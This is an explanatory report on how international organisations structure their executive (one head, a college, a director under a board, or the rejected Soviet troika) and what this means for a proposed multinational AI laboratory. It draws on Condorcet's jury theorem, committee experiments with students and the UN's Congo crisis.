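# One director or several: executive designs for international bodies and for a joint AI project

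## Which kinds of executive are being compared, and why for a joint AI project?

An international organisation is a body that several states create, usually by treaty, to do work that none of them can do well alone, such as inspecting nuclear plants or running a particle accelerator. Delegates of the member states meet a few times a year. The executive is the person or group that runs the organisation from day to day between those meetings. It hires staff, spends the budget, carries out the organisation's decisions and acts when something goes wrong.

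Most international organisations have one person as their executive head. The United Nations has a Secretary-General, and the World Health Organization has a Director-General. The European Union instead gave much of its executive work to a commission of 27 people who make decisions by vote. In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with three people from rival blocs, but other states refused.

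The choice between these designs is topical again because governments, scientists and AI companies are discussing international bodies for artificial intelligence, including a laboratory that several governments would run together. The discussion has been more about what such a body should do than about who should be in charge. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI institutions, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority voting among the open questions.

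### Four designs

In a single-head executive, one person has the final say. Deputies advise, but they cannot outvote the head. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, and the Secretary-General appoints the staff. The Charter contains no procedure for dismissing a Secretary-General mid-term.

In a college, or collegial executive, the members decide together with equal votes and share responsibility for the result. The European Commission is the best-known international case. Equal votes do not guarantee equal influence, because somebody has to decide which proposals the college votes on, when, and in what form. This power is called agenda control, and a college whose president holds all of it can behave much like a single-head executive.

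A governing board is a body of member-state representatives that appoints, directs and can remove the executive. It normally sits above a single director, so the design to compare is a director under a strong board. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, works this way. Nearly every organisation with a single head also has some council above it, so the two designs differ in degree. A board counts as strong if it can give the director instructions and dismiss the director before the term ends.

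The troika was the Soviet plan of 1960–61 for the UN: three people from three blocs, each with a veto.

| Design | Who decides | By what rule | Who can remove the decision-makers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | One person, within the mandate | That person's final say | The UN Charter has no removal procedure; a term simply ends | UN Secretary-General |
| College | 27 commissioners, one from each member state | Majority of the members | The European Parliament can dismiss the whole college, with two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members; the president can make a single commissioner resign | European Commission |
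| Head under a strong board | A director-general runs the laboratory; a council of member states sets policy and budget | One vote per state in the council, by simple majority on most matters | The council, with two-thirds of all member states | CERN |
| Troika | Three people, from the Western, Soviet and neutral blocs | Unanimity | No rule ever took effect | Soviet plan for the UN, never adopted |

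People who argue about these designs often confuse three things that can vary separately: the number of people who decide, the interests they represent, and whether each of them has a veto. Each EU member state puts forward one commissioner, but the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and no commissioner has a veto. Delegates on CERN's council speak for their governments, but they also decide by vote, and no state can block an ordinary decision alone. The Soviet plan combined several heads with bloc loyalty and a veto for each, so we can learn little from its rejection about executives whose several heads owe their loyalty to the organisation and decide by majority.

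A small calculation shows how much depends on the decision rule, the share of votes that a decision needs. Suppose that each of three members would approve a sensible proposal with probability 0.8, and that they judge independently. One of them alone would pass 80% of such proposals. The three together, deciding by majority, would pass 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or 89.6%. With a veto for each, the figure drops to 0.8³, about 51%. So adding people made the executive slightly more likely to act, and the veto is what made it stall. (Members from rival blocs would not judge independently. Where their blocs' interests clash, a veto would block far more than this.)

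Giving each member a veto looks better when the proposal is an abuse. If each member would approve an abuse with probability 0.1, a single head lets through 10% of abuses, a majority of three 2.8%, and three members with vetoes 0.1%. So a rule that suits one kind of decision can be wrong for another in the same organisation.

### Two yardsticks

Effectiveness here means how quickly, coherently and well an executive makes and carries out decisions. Some of this can be measured, such as the time between a proposal and a decision, whether later decisions contradict earlier ones, and whether a project finished on time and within budget. But an organisation with an easy task will look well run under almost any design. The most useful evidence therefore comes from a body that changed its executive while its task stayed the same, or from two bodies with similar tasks and different executives, and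 an organisation's own account of its success is much less useful.

The second yardstick is resistance to personal domination, which means that one person makes decisions the rules assign to others, and the others can no longer stop or remove that person. By this definition, a forceful director who wins every argument does not dominate the organisation if the board can still dismiss them, but a mild one does if they have quietly taken over the board's decisions and nobody can remove them.

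The best evidence here comes from cases in which the head of an organisation overstepped the rules and colleagues or member states either stopped that person or failed to. Written rules are also evidence, but many strict ones have never been tested. A record with no such cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the heads of most international organisations control little that anyone would want to seize.

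### What a joint AI project would be

A joint AI project is a proposed organisation in which several governments would pool money, researchers and computing power to develop the most capable AI systems. People often call the idea a "CERN for AI". The organisation would train its own models. An AI inspectorate patterned on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, would instead examine models that companies or governments had built, and could do so without owning one. *International AI Institutions* also treats joint research and the enforcement of standards as separate institutional models, among the seven it describes.

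The executive of a joint AI project would matter more than that of most international bodies because it would control a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it with enough computing power. CERN's director-general runs a machine in a 27-kilometre tunnel, which nobody can take away, and CERN publishes its results. The head of the World Health Organization issues advice that governments follow or ignore. The executive of a joint AI project would decide who may use the model and for what, and when to train a stronger one. Some of these decisions would be hard to reverse. If a director copied the weights and the board then dismissed the director, the board might not recover the copy. A director might also use capable models for work that would otherwise need willing staff. Limits on an executive that are adequate for a physics laboratory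 may therefore be too loose for a joint AI project.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No joint AI project in the full sense is running. The nearest is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the support of the European Commission. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the French presidency expects the first phase to draw on resources worth more than €1 billion. Private partners have initially committed €800 million over five years, part of it in computing time and engineering help. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start.

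It is doubtful that this laboratory will develop "the most capable" systems. Telecompaper reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Libnanews describes a research agenda covering models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation. The seven states are studying whether to contribute 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year. That equals about 11,400 processors running continuously, while the largest American companies have clusters of well over 100,000.

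Its structure is still informative, because the founders have had to answer some of the questions about an executive. The states are preparing a public consortium that will pool their computing capacity and be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit company. The laboratory will hire researchers, choose projects and share out computing time. An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs, who sit in a personal capacity, will help to choose its leadership, which will set the first programmes. This comes closest to a head under a board, though much depends on how far the consortium can instruct the leaders it appoints. Libnanews also points out that the launch statement leaves open the licences under which the laboratory would publish its models and their parameters. For a laboratory with very powerful models, that would be among the most important decisions.

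The United States and China, which lead in AI, have agreed on much less. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred word for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), this was still unclear nearly two months later, and the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what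 either side should do after an alert.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, so the only evidence for it is Bessent's account. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A dialogue or a message line owns no models and doesn't need an executive, and there is no evidence in the record that either government is about to hand its best systems to a shared executive.

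Other governments and many scientists want more, but mostly oversight, by international bodies that would not build models. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents (Report 2026, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, relaying Reuters).

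The idea of merging the leading laboratories came up that same month inside OpenAI. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) notes that the report relies on two people familiar with the meeting and that what it describes is not official OpenAI strategy.

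One proposal was an inspectorate like the IAEA. Another was a merger, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In the last, which Altman called "terrible", a single company would pull so far ahead that it could stop all the others. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* reports that he appeared to favour the inspectorate, and that he and other OpenAI leaders had argued for such a body in 2023. In October, then, Altman described a joint AI project but did not propose one.

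The accounts of the merger also differ on whether an international organisation would manage the models, which matters for the merger's executive. In The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, the laboratories merge or send their research through one consortium, which supplies models to the participating nations. In Huxiu's account, the companies merge and an international organisation manages the most advanced models. Under the first version, governments could end up as customers of a very large company whose owners would choose its head. Only the second is clearly a joint AI project as defined above.

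Altman's own published text is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), which he signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman. They ask AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. This is an agreement between separate companies. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say who would check that the companies comply or what would happen to one that did not.

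## Do groups decide better than one person, and are they slower?

The best-known argument for a single head is in *Federalist 70* (1788), a newspaper essay Alexander Hamilton wrote to urge New York to ratify the proposed American constitution. He defended its one-person presidency by arguing that good government needs "energy" in the executive, because a feeble executive carries out even good laws badly. He thought one person would decide faster than several, act with more vigour and keep secrets better.

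Critics of the draft wanted either several chiefs of equal rank or one chief under a council's control, and Hamilton thought much the same objections applied to both. He argued that equals quarrel, and that in an emergency their quarrel can delay the measures the state most needs. He gave special weight to the objection that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". When they share a decision that goes badly, each can blame the others, and the public cannot tell whom to remove.

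Hamilton acknowledged that his historical evidence was thin. *Federalist 70* cites the Achaeans, a league of Greek cities that tried having two chief magistrates and went back to one, and the quarrels between Rome's two consuls. Both examples involve two equals, who have no majority when they disagree, so they are a poor guide to how a body of five or nine would decide by vote.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wrote that boards "are screens", meaning that they hide who is to blame. John Stuart Mill took up the phrase and explained that when a board votes in secret, nobody outside learns who supported an act, so nobody answers for it. Mill thought some responsibility survives when every member has to assent in person. His complaint is therefore largely about secret majority votes, and an organisation can address much of it by publishing how each member voted, as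 the Bank of England does for the committee that sets its interest rate.

Hamilton also thought a small group was more dangerous to liberty than one person, because an "artful leader" could unite the influence of its members, whereas the public would watch a lone chief more closely. His argument is a guess about how closely people watch, and it holds only if somebody can watch and act on what they see.

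More than a century later, the German sociologist Max Weber's *Economy and Society* gave a fuller account of what groups gain and lose by deciding together. The account first appeared in English in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Weber distinguished bodies that act only after a vote from sets of officials who each hold the whole power and can veto one another, as Roman magistrates could. He thought a voting body weighs its decisions more thoroughly and can make administration more objective and honest. But it also decides more slowly, its policy is less consistent, and nobody is clearly responsible for the result. He wrote that personal responsibility disappears almost entirely in large bodies.

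Weber expected the costs of group decisions to outweigh the benefits. He thought big tasks that need quick and consistent solutions would pass to one person, and that where a college kept an executive role, its leading member would come to dominate it, as prime ministers had come to dominate cabinets. One of his examples was Prussia, where reformers replaced collegial councils with departments under single heads after Napoleon defeated the country in 1806. *Collegial State Administration* treats this change as a cornerstone of later management theory. But Weber also thought single heads were easier to sway, which was why very large business interests preferred to deal with one. He expected advisory colleges to last because they let a single head hear several experts and still decide alone. The Roman Senate, however, probably only advised the magistrates at first and came to direct them because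 it controlled the money.

Weber drew these conclusions from a wide sweep of history, in which the states that kept their colleges differed from the others in many ways. Central banks have since moved towards committees. A 1999 survey found that 79 of 88 central banks set interest rates with some form of committee. This fits Weber's view that organisations still choose colleges where thoroughness matters more than speed, since a central bank normally has weeks to decide. It also suggests that the choice between one head and several depends more on the kind of decision than on any general law that single heads prevail.

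### What a majority adds

The mathematical case for groups comes from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of people vote between two options, one of them correct, and that each person is right with the same probability *p*. It also assumes that they judge independently, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. If *p* is above one half, a majority is right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, a larger group does worse.

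Suppose each member is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among three members is right when all three are (0.7³, or 34.3%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%), which makes 78.4%. With five members the figure is 83.7%, and with nine it is 90.1%. Going from one person to five adds almost 14 points, but the next four people add only about six.

If each member is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because most experts hold the same mistaken view on the question, a majority vote of three people is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of nine only 27%.

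Independence is the hardest condition for real groups to meet, because members of one executive usually read the same briefing. Suppose the briefing is sound four times out of five, and each member judges correctly 80% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it misleads. Each member is then right 70% of the time. But a majority of nine is right about 80% of the time, instead of the 90% it would reach if the members judged independently. Adding more members barely changes this, because most of them go wrong together when the briefing misleads.

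Deference to a chair reduces accuracy in a similar way. If one member of a committee of three always votes with the chair, the chair controls two of the three votes, and the committee is right only as often as the chair is, 70% of the time. In a committee of nine, four such followers cancel the whole gain over a single decision-maker, and two cut it from about 20 percentage points to 12. Such a committee might still record a comfortable majority on every vote.

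So the theorem supports an executive with several members only if they bring separate information and are willing to disagree. It doesn't show that a group of any size would be wise, and it doesn't cover how long the group takes to decide.

### Experiments with interest rates

Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, got the impression from serving on its rate-setting committee that committees are slow to change course. He and John Morgan tested this in two experiments with students at Princeton, reported in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000), a working paper that became a journal article in 2005. Each experiment had 20 sessions, and in each session five students played the same game both alone and as a group.

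In one game, the students watched a computer draw from an urn of balls, half red and half blue. At an unannounced moment within the first ten draws, the mixture changed to 70% of one colour, and the students had to say which. A correct answer added 60 points to a base of 40, and they lost one point for every draw they waited after the change. In the other game, they set the interest rate in a simple model economy for 20 simulated quarters. At a random moment a lasting shock hit the economy, and the students lost points for every quarter in which unemployment or inflation missed its target.

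Clare Lombardelli, James Proudman and James Talbot, of the Bank of England, then ran a similar game with 170 students at the London School of Economics (LSE), described in *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005). The students were divided into 34 committees of five and played four rounds alone, eight as a committee and four alone again. In the committee rounds, each student typed in an interest rate and the computer applied the median (middle) value, which a single extreme vote can hardly move.

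| Experiment | Mean score alone | Mean score in groups | New data before acting, alone | New data before acting, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, Princeton | 83.7 | 86.8 | 6.40 draws | 6.60 draws |
| Interest rates, Princeton | 85.3 | 88.3 | 2.45 quarters | 2.30 quarters |
| Interest rates, LSE | 41 | 68 | not reported | not reported |

Groups scored about 3.5% higher than individuals in both Princeton games, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, and the differences in speed were negligible. In the urn game, groups named the right colour 89.3% of the time, against 84.3% for students playing alone. In the interest-rate game, the groups' first move was in the right direction 90.5% of the time, against 84.3%. The urn game left little room for a larger gain. Blinder and Morgan calculated that even a perfect strategy could average no more than 89.25 points, so the groups closed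 over half the gap between the students' solo scores and that maximum.

By Condorcet's formula, five people who judge independently and are each right 84.3% of the time would produce a correct majority about 97% of the time. The Princeton groups were right only 89.3% of the time. One likely reason is that all five students in a group saw the same balls, so an unlucky run of draws misled them all.

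The large gap at the LSE may overstate the committees' advantage, because the scoring was harsher there and the solo average includes the first rounds, when many students had little idea what they were doing. The average solo score rose from 23 in the first round to 53 in the last. A fairer comparison uses only the final four solo rounds, after all the students' practice, when they averaged 51, still 17 points below the committees' 68.

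Lombardelli and colleagues also found that part of the improvement came from committees offsetting the decisions of bad players. Some students playing alone got very negative scores in the model economy, while only one committee score in the sample fell below zero. Similarly, at Princeton, individual scores in the interest-rate game varied about twice as much as group scores. An executive that has to avoid rare disasters might value this consistency more than the small rise in the average score.

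But the committees also beat their own median player, by 12.9 points in the comparison with the final solo rounds, so they were doing more than ignoring their worst members. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to members learning from one another's votes. Committees that could discuss their decisions did no better than those that could only see one another's votes, scoring 67 against 69, a difference small enough to be chance. The three economists doubted that this would hold for real policy, which is far more complex than their game.

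While testing the set-up, the experimenters also noticed that when a committee gathered round one computer, its decisions leaned towards those of whoever typed in the votes, who became a sort of chairperson. They therefore sat the members at separate computers. This is a small observation from a trial run, but it suggests that someone in a group of equals can gain a chair's influence with little formal power.

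### Does a unanimity rule slow a group down?

Blinder and Morgan expected groups to be slower under a unanimity rule than under majority rule, and they had every group play under both. Scores were nearly identical. In the urn game, groups acted slightly sooner under unanimity, after 6.34 draws on average, compared with 6.85 under majority rule. The published article, *Are two heads better than one? Monetary policy by committee*, still concludes that groups do better than individuals under either rule.

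This result does not seem to support vetoes, even though a unanimity rule gives one to each member. The researchers saw that once three or four students agreed, the others went along almost at once, and an observer who had not heard the instructions could hardly tell which rule applied. All five students earned the same money from the same score, none answered to a government, and none gained anything from blocking. The experiment therefore does not test vetoes held by people with opposed interests, as in the Soviet plan for the UN.

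Blinder and Morgan wondered whether the groups agreed quickly because of peer pressure or a wish to cooperate. If so, the last one or two students to agree were no longer judging independently, and their agreement added little to the group's accuracy.

### Does a group need a leader?

Almost every real committee has a chair, but the early experiments had none. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) tested whether having a leader matters, using 252 students at the University of California, Berkeley. They formed 21 groups of four and 21 of eight, and gave about half of the groups a leader. The leader was the student who had scored highest when playing alone, on average 10.8 points above the rest of the group. Leaders announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double the group's score.

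The Berkeley groups again did better than individuals without needing more data. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, and the difference was often too small to distinguish from chance. This fits Condorcet's theorem, in which the gains shrink as members are added. Groups with leaders did no better than those without. Blinder and Morgan called this their most surprising finding but interpreted it cautiously, because a leader has little scope to lead in a 90-minute experiment. For instance, the leader's tie-breaking vote was seldom needed.

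These leaders also could not overrule anybody, so the experiment compares a group of equals with a group that has a weak chair. It does not test a single-head executive. Blinder and Morgan draw another possible reason for the result from the psychological literature. A good leader may be someone who gets others to speak frankly, and the best player of the game is not necessarily good at that.

Real committees differ a great deal in how much the chair counts. Blinder sorts them into three types, which are useful for executives of all kinds:

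- In an *individualistic* committee the members vote as they see fit and the majority more or less decides. The Bank of England's committee is his example. Mervyn King, when he was governor, let his colleagues outvote him, partly to make the point that they could.
- A *genuinely collegial* committee looks for a consensus that all members can support, with a chair who may lead firmly or gently. Blinder and Morgan put the Governing Council of the European Central Bank here.
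- In an *autocratically collegial* committee the chair comes close to dictating the decision and the others go along. The Federal Reserve's committee under Alan Greenspan belongs here. A statistical study of an earlier chairman, Arthur Burns, estimated that his views weighed about as much as those of all the other members combined.

The Federal Reserve's committee became autocratic, and stopped being so under Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, without new voting rules. A committee's type depends on its habits, the chair's standing and who prepares the proposals. An autocratic committee loses most of the gain in accuracy that, in Condorcet's argument, is the reason for having several members. But its members can still refuse a proposal, which a single head's deputies cannot do.

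### What students setting interest rates cannot tell us

Blinder and Morgan found that groups were "no slower" than individuals, but they measured speed by how much new information a group wanted before it acted, because nobody minds how many hours a central bank's meeting lasts. They did not record time on the clock, but they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by that measure. Nobody in the experiments was under time pressure either. A laboratory that discovers someone copying its model weights may have to cut off access within minutes, so the time a group needs to assemble and talk matters most. The experiments do not support running such a response by committee.

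Groups can also decide worse under pressure. Lombardelli and colleagues cite a 1972 study of American foreign policy decisions by the psychologist Irving Janis, who found that a close-knit group with a dominant leader could reach decisions that most of its members disagreed with, especially when time was short. The remedy was a frank exchange of views at the start of the meeting, which is hard to arrange in an emergency. A group that meets only in a crisis may therefore be slower than one person without deciding any better.

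The students' task also lacked most of what an executive does. They chose one number, the computer carried out the choice perfectly, and they saw their score within moments. The head of a research laboratory hires people, divides scarce computing time between teams, drops projects and learns only years later whether these decisions were right. Five directors can give contradictory orders to a staff, but the computer accepted only a single interest rate, so the experiments did not test Weber's worry about consistency. Nor did they test Hamilton's and Bentham's complaint about blame, because no student had to answer for a bad result in public.

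Advocates of a single head can also object that the main results compare a group with its average member, whereas a laboratory would not pick its director at random from a committee. In the LSE experiment, when the researchers judged players by the final solo rounds, committees beat all their members except the best, over whom they had no clear advantage. Lombardelli and colleagues reply that it is hard to know in advance who the best person is. That reply is strong when candidates have no track record, but weaker when one is a physicist or engineer who has already run large projects well. Even then, past success at building things may be a poor guide to someone's judgement on whether a new model is safe to release.

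The experiments may understate the advantages of groups for two reasons. The students had the same information and similar training, while a real executive could include a security specialist, an engineer and a lawyer who each see something the others miss. The students also had no conflicts of interest, so the experiments did not test whether a group could stop a member who was acting for private ends.

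The London game borrowed much from the Princeton one, and the Berkeley game reused the Princeton model. The agreement among the three experiments is good evidence that the result was not a fluke of one campus, but weaker evidence that it carries over to different tasks. The result applies best to decisions that resemble the game, in which a few people with a shared aim weigh uncertain evidence and have time to talk. Whether the evidence from a safety test justifies training a larger model could be such a decision, provided the people judging it do not all rely on a single summary from the team that wants to go ahead.

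## Why was a three-headed UN executive rejected?

The Soviet plan for a troika to head the UN came out of a quarrel among member states over how the Secretary-General was using his discretion in the Congo.

### The dispute over the Congo

The Congo became independent of Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks its army had mutinied, Belgian troops had returned uninvited, and the mineral-rich province of Katanga had declared independence. The prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, asked the UN for help. In mid-July the Security Council authorised the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden, to provide military assistance until the Congo's own forces could do their job.

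The basic mandate was one paragraph long, and Hammarskjöld had to work out much of the rest. He decided that UN troops should not conquer Katanga for the government, and Lumumba turned to the Soviet Union for aircraft and trucks. Early in September the Congolese president, Joseph Kasavubu, dismissed Lumumba, who declared the president dismissed in return. UN officials in the capital then closed the airports and the radio station to prevent fighting, but this hurt Lumumba more, because Kasavubu could still broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river.

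Hammarskjöld (1961) later explained in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* that the resolution told him to consult the Congolese government. This was little help once two rival centres, backed by different UN members, each claimed to be the government.

Most member states thought Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had handled the Congo crisis well. At an emergency session in September 1960, the General Assembly endorsed his handling of it, and no state voted against.

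### Khrushchev's proposal

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, came to New York to argue the opposite. On 22 September, the day before Khrushchev spoke, President Eisenhower praised Hammarskjöld before the Assembly. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, UN officials worried that the praise would give "ammunition" to people who thought the Secretary-General favoured the West.

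According to the United Nations (1960) record of that speech, he objected that one official directed the whole staff and "alone interprets and executes" the decisions of the Security Council and the Assembly. He said that the Western powers nominated candidates who suited them and that the staff was just as one-sided. He wanted to replace the post with three people, one each from the Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutral states.

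Disarmament was another reason Khrushchev wanted a three-headed executive. Both sides' plans included an international armed force once states had disarmed, and he asked who would command it. "We cannot rely on the conscience of the Secretary-General", he told the Assembly on 3 October, because capitalist, communist and neutral countries each had their own ethics.

In that second speech, reproduced in the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960), he also answered the objection that three heads would paralyse the UN. He said their job would be to find decisions that took account of all three groups, and that decisions serving only the West were unrealistic anyway because the West could no longer impose them by force.

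Khrushchev was offering each group a guarantee that the executive would never act against its interests, which only a veto could provide. The Soviet Union already had a veto in the Security Council but not in the General Assembly, which had just endorsed the Congo operation over Soviet objections. With a troika, an official from the Soviet bloc could have stopped the UN from carrying out a decision the Assembly had already passed.

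The plan was unlikely to be adopted because the Charter provides for one Secretary-General, and an amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States. Khrushchev had more leverage through his veto over the choice of the next Secretary-General.

Khrushchev called on Hammarskjöld to resign. In his reply that afternoon, *Svarstal till Nikita Chrusjtjov*, Hammarskjöld (1960) conceded that the Soviet refusal to work with him might seem a strong reason to go. But Moscow had also made clear that it would accept no new Secretary-General, only an arrangement that in his judgement would make an effective executive impossible. He said that by resigning he would "throw the Organization to the winds". He added that all members except the great powers needed the UN for their protection, and that he would stay as long as those members wished.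 The Assembly gave him an ovation.

Reactions among the smaller states varied. King Hussein of Jordan called the attack on the Secretary-General's powers a barely concealed attempt to destroy the UN. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, agreed with Khrushchev that the UN's structure favoured Europe and the Americas, but he did not want to press for any change that required amending the Charter immediately.

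After Hammarskjöld decided to stay, the Soviet Union boycotted him, and both it and France refused to pay their share of the Congo operation. According to the United Nations' *U Thant*, a short history of Hammarskjöld's successor's years in office, the operation cost $120 million in 1961, compared with a Secretariat budget of under $70 million the year before. Khrushchev had warned that states would not recognise decisions that harmed them. A single head could go on making decisions without Soviet consent, but he could not make Moscow pay to carry them out.

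### The Soviet case in private

Khrushchev argued more coolly in private. The day after his first speech he met Gamal Abdel Nasser, president of the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria. According to the Wilson Center's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960), he said that America would never tolerate a Secretary-General who acted in the interests of the socialist countries, so Moscow had no reason to tolerate one who acted in America's. He made the same argument in public, telling the Assembly that a Secretary-General from a socialist country would be the better choice, but he understood that the West would not trust one.

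Khrushchev told Nasser that he had nothing against Hammarskjöld, who was "far from being the worst possible candidate", and that the Soviet government would have voted for him if the West had chosen him as its member of the three. This fits badly with what Khrushchev said in public nine days later, when he demanded that Hammarskjöld resign for having "violated the elementary principles of justice", but it shows that he objected to the design of the office.

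Nasser agreed that UN staff in the Congo had mostly favoured the West. He attributed this to the powers the Security Council had granted and to the people who carried out the orders. He said that when the UN command ordered his troops to seize the airfield in the Congolese capital, they refused to shoot at Congolese soldiers. He also recalled that after the Suez war the UN command had kept Egyptian aircraft off an airfield in Sinai until Egypt sent a battalion, and added that Lumumba had no battalion to send. On this account, a state's protection against the executive depended partly on its own soldiers and officials, and a three-headed executive would not have changed that.

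News of Lumumba's murder hardened Khrushchev's position. In *Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (1961), he dictated the outline of a letter to Asian and African governments and accused Hammarskjöld of the killing. The accusation was false, because the Katangan authorities had shot Lumumba, with Belgian officers present. But UN troops had not stepped in when Lumumba's enemies captured him, which made the charge easier to believe. Khrushchev argued that under the existing structure any Secretary-General, "Hammarskjold or someone else", would be a stooge of the colonial powers. He said he wanted no advantage for the socialist camp, only an end to domination by others. If the UN refused to change, he said, the Soviet Union could not remain in it and help it appear to be an international body.

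Khrushchev had some evidence of Western influence over the Secretariat. Until the early 1960s, the United States and its Latin American allies had a majority in the Assembly, which gave them control of the Secretariat's budget. But the Soviet Union could veto any candidate for Secretary-General, and it had accepted Hammarskjöld in 1953 and again in 1957.

### Can an official be neutral?

In the spring of 1961 the American columnist Walter Lippmann reported Khrushchev's view that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Hammarskjöld answered in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May that if Khrushchev was right, governments would have to rethink everything they had built since 1919.

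He began with the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Its planners first imagined nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, who would take turns serving the League's council. The first Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, instead recruited an international staff who took instructions from no government. Drummond's staff avoided controversy largely by not making political judgements. They prepared papers without recommending a decision, then carried out what the member states decided.

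Hammarskjöld argued that a UN Secretary-General cannot do the same, because the Charter allows the Security Council and the Assembly to give him political tasks. He sent hard questions back to them when he could. But often no solution had the majority it needed, and the members, knowing this, left the problem to him. If he then did nothing, he would be failing to carry out a decision that was still in force.

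Hammarskjöld answered Khrushchev that neutrality is a matter of conduct. An official may have sympathies and ideals, as a judge does, but has to know them and keep them from influencing what he does. Two weeks later he told a press conference that "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action". He also looked to the Charter, international law and earlier resolutions for guidance, talked privately with delegations, and set up advisory committees on the Congo and on the UN force in Egypt, with members from states of differing politics. He said these steps left less room for personal judgement, but still enough to expose him to accusations of bias.

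The comparison with a judge is weaker than it looks, because a party that loses in court can usually appeal. A state that disliked Hammarskjöld's reading of a vague mandate needed a new resolution to correct it, and any permanent member could veto one in the Security Council. His reading therefore stood by default, and Khrushchev's complaint about one man who interprets everything is strongest here. Hammarskjöld admitted that the matter ultimately depended on integrity, which member states cannot inspect.

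Pressure on UN staff also came from the West. Hammarskjöld noted that American authorities had investigated the loyalty of US citizens on the staff in 1952 and 1953, and that the UN had insisted it would not dismiss anyone on a government's suspicion alone. An official who owes his post to his own government's bloc could hardly take that position.

### From three deputies to eight advisers

Some neutral states sought a compromise. In June 1961 a committee of eight experts reported on reorganising the Secretariat, and its members from Ghana, India and the United Arab Republic proposed three deputies under the Secretary-General to represent "the main political trends in the world today". *Plans For Changed U.N. Administration* (The Press, 1961) reported that Hammarskjöld rejected both the troika and this milder plan. He said that grouping by blocs would go against the Charter, would conflict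 with the wide geographical spread of jobs and could not be justified on grounds of equity.

He proposed instead five assistants for political work and nine for administration. Two of the five political posts would go to the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other three to countries outside the blocs. So he was willing to have senior officials from the rival powers, but he refused a second tier whose members spoke for a bloc.

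Hammarskjöld died on 18 September 1961, when his aircraft crashed in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, on the way to talks about the Congo. A week later President Kennedy told the General Assembly that even a troika, a Russian sled with three horses, has only one driver. He argued that three executives would let each great power judge its own case. He also appealed to the smaller states, saying that weakening the Secretary-General would weaken the Assembly that the office served, which was the one place where they counted equally.

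The Soviet Union began to retreat within days. Papers Past's *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*, a newspaper report of 3 October, describes a Soviet proposal for one provisional head until April 1963, with three deputies from the Soviet Union, the United States and an Asian or African country. Moscow denied that the deputies would have a veto. But the head would have to "seek to achieve mutual agreement" with them on major questions, and American delegates privately warned that the Soviets might later interpret this as a veto.

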